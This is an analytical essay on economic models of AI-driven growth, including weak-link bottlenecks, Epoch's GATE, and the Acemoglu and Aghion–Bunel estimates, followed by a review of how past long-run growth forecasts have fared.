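Even with exact values of λ and β, a forecast would be unreliable if its equations left out something that limits growth. Economists who share most of their theory disagree about such limits, and even one economist can reach very different forecasts by changing what the model includes. Charles Jones, who founded semi-endogenous growth theory, co-wrote two forecasts in 2026. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), US growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the automation of the past. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues 2026), it reaches 15 percent by 2030 in the most extreme of three scenarios. Anton Korinek also worked on the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that reaches infinity within six years.

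### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

These models treat production as a collection of tasks. People or machines can do each task, firms choose whichever is cheaper, and automation means switching a task from people to machines. How much automation benefits the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks cannot replace each other, so a restaurant with an infinitely fast kitchen could serve no more meals than its waiters could carry. At 1 or above, no single task is essential.

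At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula that Benjamin Jones and Davidson argued over takes a simple form. For two equally important groups of tasks with productivities a and b, output is

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

Suppose both productivities start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, output rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. If AI makes it infinitely productive, 1/a disappears and output is 2. Infinite speed on half of all tasks therefore only doubles output. Other elasticities give very different answers:

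| Elasticity of substitution | Output if half of tasks become 10 times as productive | Output if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti give a general version. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

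(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. They put cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, at a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3.

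These figures assume that the same number of people keep working on the other tasks. In reality, people who lost cognitive jobs could move to the tasks that still needed workers. If labour were the only input and everyone could move freely, infinite productivity on half of all tasks would raise output fourfold instead of twofold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.7-fold at 0.3. The gain is still finite, but its size depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs.

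Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, arguing from the elasticity between capital and labour, which most studies put below 1 and the studies they cite put between about 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than that between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of US business income that goes to computers, which rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income should fall as the input becomes abundant. However, Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates based on occupations are above 1, and they use 0.5.

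All these estimates come from modest changes in the mix of inputs. A forecast with infinitely productive AI assumes that the same elasticity holds when one input is almost unlimited. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, warns that the further a model is pushed beyond the setting it was built for, the less one can assume that its simplifications are harmless.

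### Weak links in past and future automation

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and they use the history of automation to estimate how much these links matter. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across the US business sector. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The tasks that people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

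For this history, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and to estimate what fraction of them firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the history no longer shows that automation was the main source of growth. The estimates are also still changing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

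To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research improves machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They simulate two cases. In the first, machines improve relative to people at the historical rate for the business sector. Growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

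Jones and Tonetti use Φ for the strength of the loop, which corresponds to the exponent 1 + ε in the equation for self-improving software. In the computer run, Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2 percent, so the singularity formula gives a date 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years, from the start. The full simulation takes about 40 years because the economy has to automate its weak links along the way. In the business-sector run, Φ is 0.95, just below the threshold, so growth moves very slowly towards 19 percent a year instead of exploding.

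Weak links delay a growth explosion more reliably than they prevent one. The low elasticity helps keep Φ below 1. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the other inputs were unchanged, Φ for the business sector would be 1.3, according to Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula linking Φ to the elasticity and the pace of automation. Growth would then eventually explode there too, but it would take well over a century from a starting rate of 2 percent.

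The dates also change between versions of the paper, which is described as preliminary. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written in July, quotes growth of 13 percent in 2040 for the computer run, while the March version has 9.6 percent.

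### GATE and its 25 trillion dollars

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) also includes bottlenecks between tasks, but it forecasts far faster growth. The model links investment in chips and AI research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to output. It then calculates how much investment would make people best off over time. Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

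Such rates are compatible with the limits in the table, because a finite gain in output can produce very fast growth if it happens within a few years. At GATE's default elasticity of about 0.6, infinite productivity on a third of tasks raises output by almost 90 percent. An economy that made this gain in four years would grow by about 17 percent a year. In GATE, people can also move to the remaining tasks, which raises output further.

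With its default settings, GATE predicted 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. They therefore added three optional constraints. In the first, AI companies invest too little because they capture only part of the benefit of their research. In the second, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. In the third, people cannot move to other tasks when AI takes over their own. With all three switched on, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

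GATE also predicts far more AI investment in the present than is actually taking place. Its optimal level for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The figure is high because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work, having it even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum. Adding the constraint on what companies can capture barely changed the figure. Adding investors' uncertainty as well reduced it to about 15 percent of world output, still many times the actual level.

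Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the gap. They mention possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to believe in drastic change. They also accept that investors may be accounting for something the model omits. Even so, they treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That interpretation is generous to the model. GATE's growth forecasts depend partly on this huge investment, so if it does not happen, the forecasts lose one of their main supports, whether or not investors are wrong.

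Potlogea and Ho also worry about how they tried to slow growth in their model. If they had kept adding bottlenecks until growth looked reasonable, the forecast would have reflected their own idea of what is reasonable, so they left the three constraints out of the default version. But leaving a constraint out is also a choice, and it pushes the forecast toward faster growth. A better rule is to include a constraint when evidence other than the forecast supports it, as birth statistics support the demographic transition. The time it takes to build a power station passes this test because anyone can measure it without a growth model, but an "uncertainty" setting chosen because it lowers growth does not.

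Potlogea and Ho argue for moderate confidence. They find it hard to justify near-certainty either that explosive growth will happen or that it is impossible. Critics have faulted GATE for leaving out factors that would slow growth (the slow spread of new technology through the economy and the need for robots) and factors that would speed it up (a software intelligence explosion and general technical progress outside AI).

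### One formula, a tenfold difference

Daron Acemoglu published a much lower forecast in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel answered it in the same year with the same formula and different inputs. The formula relies on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 2 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.2 percent. Adding up such savings over all the tasks that AI affects gives

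productivity gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of the economy's tasks that AI could affect. The profitable share is the fraction of those tasks where using AI is worth the cost. The labour share converts savings on labour into savings on total cost. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the two sets of inputs and adds the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, who use a similar formula as an approximation:

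| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Profitable share, or share where people use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

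Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's. A factor of 3 comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI, and a factor of about 2.2 from the share of those tasks where using AI is profitable. The other two inputs matter less. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu took the exposed share from earlier research on which tasks AI and computer vision could do, and assumed that the cost of using AI might exceed the benefit in about three quarters of these cases. He estimates that GDP will most likely rise by about 1.1 percent over ten years as a result. Both shares depend on how good and how cheap AI is, so estimates from 2024 could become outdated quickly even if the formula is right.

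The formula omits the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. This approximation works for small savings, when the elasticity hardly matters. It does matter for large savings, so Korinek and colleagues solve the full model instead. The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any new products or faster research that AI might bring.

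### What 15 percent growth requires

Korinek and colleagues do not present their scenarios as predictions or assign them probabilities. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves and what happens to workers. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's work by 2030, or almost half of all cognitive work. In 90 percent of those cases it replaces workers rather than assisting them, and no new tasks appear for people to do.

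| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hardly any of this growth comes from the feedback loop at the centre of most takeoff models. Faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. The model includes an idea production function, but better ideas do not speed up automation, so the model cannot produce a singularity. AI in the model also cannot do physical work. Korinek and colleagues therefore think their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably too low.

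The 15 percent comes from AI spreading quickly through a fixed set of tasks. The model limits those tasks to today's cognitive work, so this source of growth would shrink as AI approached that limit. The figure describes the twelve months before 2030, when AI is still spreading fast, and doesn't imply that growth would stay that high.

The extreme scenario also needs 56 percent more capital. In the model, capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the increase equals almost two years of GDP. Companies would have to build nearly all of this between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, which implies extra investment of roughly half of GDP every year. Jones and Tonetti put normal investment at a fifth of GDP. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this by pointing out that much of it would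 be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two.

The scenario's result is sensitive to the assumption that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what it earns. If capital grew by only 1 percent, the same equations would put the gain in GDP by 2030 at 29 percent instead of 43 percent, leaving unemployment out of both figures. This scenario raises the same doubt as GATE's $25 trillion, because in both cases very fast growth requires investment on a scale that no one has yet seen.

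In a September 2026 essay, which OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* summarises, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas judge double-digit growth in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. Those they criticise include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Earlier work by Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, which Korinek and colleagues use to model the supply of capital, describes one mechanism that would keep growth down. Automation raises demand for capital, but households build up more wealth only when returns rise, and this takes decades. In the meantime capital is scarce and expensive, which limits how much firms can gain from automating.

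Moll and Imas do not strictly contradict Korinek and colleagues, who give no probability for their extreme scenario and so do not predict that it will happen. Moll and Imas disagree with anyone who reads that scenario as likely.

### Inputs, structure and time horizon

Some of these disagreements are only about the numbers. Aghion and Bunel use the same equation as Acemoglu but put different values into it. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. Evidence on what AI can do and how widely firms use it could settle disputes like these within a few years.

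Other disagreements concern the structure of the models:

| | Jones and Tonetti | Korinek and colleagues | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Can machines take over physical tasks? | yes | no | yes, without modelling robots |
| Does research speed up automation? | yes | no | yes, through better AI |
| What sets the pace of automation? | the model | the scenario | investment |
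| Growth | 6% in 2030 in the faster run | 2.4–15.4% in 2030 | 23% in 2027 by default |

Korinek and colleagues leave out both physical automation and the research loop, yet their extreme scenario has much faster growth in 2030 than either of Jones and Tonetti's runs. This is because they choose the pace of automation, whereas Jones and Tonetti start from a historical pace and use the model to calculate the rest. The assumed speed of automation can matter more over a few years than whether the model contains a feedback loop, but the loop matters more over several decades because it determines whether growth eventually fades or explodes.

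Different time horizons can also make similar beliefs look opposed. Suppose AI makes all cognitive work infinitely productive and this raises output by 50 percent, as it would at an elasticity of 0.5. That gain adds almost 11 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over four years, but less than 3 if it is spread over 15. An economist who expects 5 percent growth over the next 15 years and one who expects a short burst of 13 percent may therefore disagree only about the speed of adoption. Forecasters should state both the peak growth rate and how long they expect it to last.

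### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks

Those who think bottlenecks are decisive argue that economic growth depends on the tasks that improve slowly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of such bottlenecks.

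The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) adds that some bottlenecks come from what customers want. Machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington pay baristas several times what similar workers earn in India, because Washington customers can afford human service. Better AI will not remove this constraint if people keep spending much of their income on other people's time. The essay also argues that an economy of machines building machines would soon produce more than anyone wanted to consume, causing profits to collapse.

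The main reply is that, unlike earlier machines, AI could take over the remaining tasks. Weak links limited the benefits of computers because people had to do everything that computers could not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out if AI can broadly replace human labour. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports the reply in principle, because growth in the model explodes whenever machines can do every task.

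Physical production also limits growth, but apparently not to a low rate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own machines, using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. With today's production methods, and output concentrated in the industries that this growth needs most, the economy could double in about a year, a growth rate well above the 30 percent threshold. The calculation assumes full automation from the start, so it doesn't show when, or whether, the economy could reach that point.

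Much therefore depends on whether some essential tasks always need people, and on how easily other tasks can substitute for them. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that infinite productivity on the other 95 percent would raise output 3.6-fold at their elasticity of 0.3, and roughly a hundredfold at GATE's value. Output growing at 30 percent a year would reach the lower limit in about five years and the higher one in almost 18. A permanent bottleneck would end explosive growth in both cases, but it would not necessarily prevent it from starting.

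Barista wages and customers' tastes are good evidence that some such tasks will remain, but weaker evidence of how much of the economy those tasks will make up, because people have chosen human service at today's prices and with today's machines. If AI starts to take over the weak links, computing's share of income should rise, since AI would be doing work that people are now paid for. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, which cover the years before AI could do much of this work, the share going to computers fell.

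## How economic growth forecasts have fared

It is too early to know whether Acemoglu or Aghion and Bunel put better numbers into their formula. But economists have forecast long-run growth for almost a century, long enough to check the older forecasts. Some predicted far too much growth and others far too little. In most cases the forecaster wrongly assumed that a growth rate or relationship from recent decades would continue.

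### Secular stagnation and the postwar boom

In December 1938 the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen told the American Economic Association that the United States faced "secular stagnation", a long period of weak investment and high unemployment. He reasoned that companies invest when the population grows, when new territory opens up and when inventions require new equipment. The American frontier had closed, and population growth had fallen from 17 million in the 1920s to about 9 million in the 1930s. Hansen doubted that inventions alone could support enough investment without heavy government spending.

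Hansen gave no growth rate, but the economy then boomed instead of stagnating. Output grew by about 4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973. Unemployment fell from about 19 percent in 1938, by the usual estimate, to an average of less than 5 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. The population grew by 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s.

The postwar economic boom is stronger evidence against Hansen's forecast than against his theory. He expected investment to follow population growth, but he did not foresee the baby boom. The government also spent far more after the war than before it, so the economic boom does not show what would have happened without that spending. A growth model with the right equation can still give a wrong forecast if its inputs are forecast wrongly. Most takeoff models also need a forecast of when AI will be able to do all research or most work.

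### Soviet output and the American textbooks

In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, the best-selling one of the postwar decades, Paul Samuelson estimated that Soviet output was about half the American level and growing faster. He forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, possibly as early as 1984 or as late as 1997 (Marginal Revolution, *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks*, 2010).

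Compound growth alone gives almost exactly these dates. *The Soviet Challenge*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article from the same period, put growth at 6 percent a year in the Soviet Union and 3 percent in the United States. At those rates, a Soviet economy half the size of the American one would have caught up in 24 years, in 1985. With Soviet growth of 5 percent, it would have taken 36 years, until 1997.

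In 1961 Samuelson's textbook forecast that Soviet output could overtake American output as early as 1984, 23 years away. By 1980 its forecast was 2002 to 2012, so the earliest date was still 22 years away. A rival textbook by Campbell McConnell also put Soviet output at half the American level in 1963, and reported that it was growing two to three times as fast. If American output had grown 3 percent a year and Soviet output 6 percent, the Soviet economy would have been about 9 percent larger by 1990. McConnell's 1990 edition still put Soviet output at half the American level, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year.

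The growth rate in these forecasts came from an exceptional decade. *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov 2006) estimates that Soviet total factor productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year in the 1930s and 2.8 percent a year in the 1950s, and that its growth then slowed. A contemporary article in Time, *Business Race with Russia*, reported that the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research institute, found that Soviet industry had grown only about a quarter as fast as the government claimed. The bureau also noted that the country had started from a low base and was moving large numbers of people into industry, which it could do only once.

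Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, attribute the error partly to the textbooks' models. Samuelson and McConnell assumed that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently. Under that assumption, a country that invests more of its output must grow faster, and who decides what to build makes little difference. Textbooks by Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, which said more about institutions, did not make the same mistake. The economist Bryan Caplan blames left-wing bias instead in *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* (Bet On It). Tarshis and Heilbroner were further to the left than Samuelson, which counts against this explanation, but the comparison covers only five textbooks.

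Optimists about Soviet growth could also appeal to a growth model. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* quotes a defence of them by the economist Brad DeLong, based on a standard production function with technology, capital and labour. He argues that central planning makes technology and organisation worse, but economists saw no strong tendency for that gap to change, so heavy investment could make up for it. In Solow's model, however, doubling the share of output invested would have raised Soviet output only from half of the American level to about 70 percent. The forecast that the Soviet Union would overtake America therefore relied on extrapolating its growth rate, which the model did not justify.

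### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model, World3, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources through feedback loops. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industrial output per person peaked early in the twenty-first century and then collapsed as resources ran short. Population fell a few decades later. With resources doubled, pollution caused the collapse instead.

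Collapse comes so reliably because exponential growth uses up any fixed stock quickly. If a resource would last s years at the present rate of use, and use grows at the rate g, it lasts

ln(1 + gs) / g years

*The Limits to Growth* estimated that known oil reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, but only 20 years if use grew by 3.9 percent a year. With the same growth, five times as much oil would last 50 years. By 2020 the world had burned more than a trillion barrels since the book appeared, yet known reserves had risen from the book's figure of 455 billion barrels to about 1.7 trillion. Companies had found more oil and better ways of extracting it, and high prices had slowed the growth in use. The book offered the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast, but its model, World3, treated resources in much the same way.

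Critics focused on what the equations left out. A group at the University of Sussex showed in *Models of Doom* (1973) that steady progress in finding resources and controlling pollution could postpone the collapse indefinitely. In a paper subtitled "Measurement without Data", William Nordhaus objected that Jay Forrester had barely tested the relationships in a closely related model against evidence, and that the model had no prices to make people economise on scarce resources.

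Later comparisons were more favorable to World3. Graham Turner found in 2008 that data for 1970 to 2000 were close to the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found the closest match in two other scenarios, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technical progress. Both imply that growth will stop within a decade or two, but only the first ends in a steep collapse. These comparisons are weak tests because the scenarios diverge mainly after about 2020. World output was still growing in 2026, so the model's main prediction has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

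### Two shifts in American productivity

American productivity is a cleaner test because official forecasters published numbers every year. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts economists made at the time. Growth in output per hour was about 3 percent a year until the mid-1960s, slowed to about 1.5 percent in the 1970s, and returned to nearly 3 percent in the late 1990s.

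The President's Council of Economic Advisers expected long-run productivity growth of 2.8 percent a year in 1970. It cut this to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973, so the council took about five years to recognize its full size. Because such errors accumulate, a forecaster who expects 2.8 percent a year when productivity grows by 1.5 percent will overestimate its level by 14 percent after ten years.

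The revival of the mid-1990s took about as long to recognise:

| Forecast made in early | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Two years after productivity growth began to accelerate, forecasts of it were slightly lower than before the acceleration. Forecasters were slow to respond partly because they relied on data that statisticians later revised substantially. By 2004 they had raised their forecasts by about one percentage point, but productivity growth slowed again shortly afterward and averaged only about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

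### How weakly past growth predicts future growth

Famous failures are a biased sample because people remember the forecasts that went badly wrong. Pritchett and Summers (2013), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, avoid this problem by comparing growth in successive decades across up to 142 countries. A country's growth in one decade explains only 6 to 13 percent of the differences between countries in the next. If one country grows 4 percentage points faster than another in one decade, the best guess for the following decade is a lead of about 1.2 points. Even this weak link can disappear over longer gaps, as the correlation of −0.02 between growth in the 1970s and the 2000s shows.

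They applied this result to China and India, whose rapid growth many official forecasts expected to continue. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had forecast growth in income per person of 6.6 percent a year for China and 6.7 percent for India between 2011 and 2030. Pritchett and Summers used only each country's past growth and income level, and predicted much slower growth from 2013 to 2023:

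| Income per person, annual growth | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 rate continues | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Regression to the mean, 2013–2023 | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Official figures for 2013–2023 | about 5.6% | a little under 5% |

The pandemic lowered growth in both countries, but in each the statistical rule came closer to the outcome than extrapolation did. It also came closer than the OECD's average rates, although those cover a longer period. Official forecasts over shorter periods tend to be too optimistic as well. In 2011, Jeffrey Frankel examined government forecasts in 33 countries and found that they overestimated growth on average. The overestimates were larger three years ahead than one year ahead, and especially large during booms.

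Economists have an even worse record with recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund reported in 2001 that private forecasters had predicted only two of 60 recessions in the 1990s a year in advance. A larger study that he co-wrote in 2018 found that they missed strong booms too. Forecasters miss recessions partly because they are asked for a single number. If a recession has a 15 percent chance of starting next year, the most likely outcome is still growth, and a competent forecaster will predict growth every time. Similarly, a forecaster whose central forecast is 3 percent world growth may still think explosive growth is possible.

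Regression to the mean describes how countries' growth rates move towards the average. It gives no reason to expect the average itself to stay the same, which matters for AI because a takeoff would raise the average.

### Why forecasts fail at structural breaks

The economist Robert Lucas gave one explanation in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships fitted to past data partly reflect what people expected and how they responded to the conditions of the time. When those conditions change, people behave differently and the relationships shift. The standard example is the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In the United States, unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969, while inflation rose from 1 percent to 5.5 percent. If that pattern had held, there would have been almost no inflation in 1975, when unemployment was 8.5 percent, but inflation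 was 9 percent. Oil prices had jumped, and workers and firms had come to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices.

Lucas was writing about changes in government policy, but his argument also applies to changes in technology. For example, firms that could automate almost everything might organise work differently, which would change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

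Michael Clements and David Hendry, in books and papers from the 1990s onwards, identified the change that does most damage to forecasts: a shift in the long-run mean. Suppose that growth tends to return to a mean m, and that half of any departure from it persists into the next year:

next year's growth = m + 0.5 × (this year's growth − m)

Suppose also that mean growth, m, has been 3 percent for decades and then drops to 1.5 percent without anyone noticing. One forecaster has the right equation and coefficient (0.5) but still uses the old mean. Another knows no economics and predicts that next year's growth will equal this year's.

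| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Forecast from the equation | "No change" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 2 | 1.88% | 2.63% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 1.69% | 2.44% | 1.88% |
| 4 | 1.59% | 2.34% | 1.69% |
| 5 | 1.55% | 2.30% | 1.59% |

The equation is 0.75 points too high every year because it keeps predicting a return to the old mean. The no-change forecast also misses the shift in the first year, but its error then halves each year. A simple rule can beat a causal model in this way because it doesn't assume a fixed mean. Clements and Hendry therefore recommend methods that adapt quickly after a break, even when another model describes the economy better.

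The no-change rule, however, treats every random fluctuation as permanent. Suppose yearly growth is the mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of s, and the mean has shifted by d. A forecaster who keeps using the old mean makes a typical error of √(s² + d²). The no-change rule carries last year's noise into the forecast, so its typical error is √2 × s, which is smaller only when d is larger than s. Edge and colleagues point out that d and s were about equal in the 1970s and 1990s, so neither method had a clear advantage.

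Comparisons of real growth forecasts have also had mixed results. Aart Kraay and George Monokroussos reported in 1999 that a purely statistical extrapolation predicted countries' growth better than an economic growth model did between 1990 and 1997, but worse between 1980 and 1997.

A compromise is to move the estimate part of the way towards each new observation. Edge and colleagues found that the following rule matched economists' productivity forecasts in both decades very closely:

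new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (actual growth − old estimate)

After a permanent shift, this rule takes almost six years to make half of the adjustment. Doubling the weight on new data would shorten that to less than three years, but forecasts would also react more to fluctuations that soon reverse. The economists were slow to notice the shifts, but their caution was reasonable given how noisy the data were.

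### The ranges that economists give

Since single forecasts do so badly, some economists now publish ranges, mostly for use in climate policy. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical method. They estimated that world income per person would grow 2.1 percent a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, a considerably wider range than in standard climate studies. According to the university's summary, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), this wider range implies a more than 35 percent chance that emissions will exceed those in the most severe standard scenario.

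The experts disagreed about both the growth rate and how uncertain it was. *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, 2015) presents bell curves fitted to the first 11 answers, with means from 0.6 to 4.3 percent. One expert's curve had a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points over 90 years, while another's was 2.16.

Explosive growth is hard to reconcile with the experts' combined range. A decade of 30 percent growth followed by eight decades of 2 percent would average 4.8 percent a year. If the range is treated as a bell curve, the probability of an average that high is about 0.7 percent. That figure depends on the assumed curve, because the survey asked only for values between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Davidson adds that the survey showed the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and nothing about earlier acceleration or AI. They rated their own expertise at about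 6 out of 10.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, relied only on data from 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their model, which appeared in final form in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), lets the trend in growth drift slowly. It gives a two-thirds chance that world income per person will grow by 1.1 to 3.0 percent a year over the next century. After a hundred years, people would be three times as rich at the lower rate and about 19 times as rich at the upper one.

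Even this wide range depends on an assumption about how far the trend can drift, which cannot be checked against the data. After fitting the model, Müller and colleagues estimated almost the same value for this parameter as they had assumed at the start, and the range widened if they assumed more drift. A century contains too few shifts in the trend to show how large they can be. The data also begin after the Industrial Revolution, and the model does not allow faster growth to cause further acceleration.

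The design of a third exercise ruled out long periods of explosive growth. In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten growth economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Charles Jones and Pietro Peretto, about average growth in rich countries up to the year 2300. This survey did ask about extremes, and the combined answers put the 1st percentile at −0.6 percent a year and the 99th at 4.4 percent. Rennert and colleagues left out one expert's answers because those answers included events that would end civilisation and distorted the combined result.

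They then used these answers to adjust the projections of Müller and colleagues. Wherever a projection went beyond both the historical extremes and the experts' range, they reset it to the limit. The upper limit over 50 years was 7 percent a year, the rate at which Equatorial Guinea grew between 1958 and 2008. Income growing at that rate rises 29-fold in 50 years, which would take 13 years at 30 percent. The limits affected less than 1 percent of the projections at each end, and they are reasonable for calculating climate damage. But because they exclude faster growth by assumption, the resulting range is not evidence against a takeoff.

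According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists asked about rapid AI progress still expect fairly modest US growth of around 4 percent a year.

### How far these failures apply to AI

Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so their errors do not favour either side of the debate about AI. Samuelson and the forecasters of the early 1970s expected too much economic growth, and von Foerster expected too much growth in world population. Hansen and forecasters in the late 1990s expected too little economic growth. Pritchett and Summers add that many people in the 1980s thought Japan would go on outcompeting the rest of the world, and that many around 2000 were too pessimistic about Africa. A forecaster who corrected for past errors would widen the range of their forecast without moving its centre far.

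The breaks were also small. American productivity growth shifted by about 1.5 percentage points in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, while a rise in world growth from 3 percent to 30 percent would be a shift of 27 points, eighteen times as large. Frequent small breaks are good evidence that more will come, but they provide little evidence about the chance of one that large.

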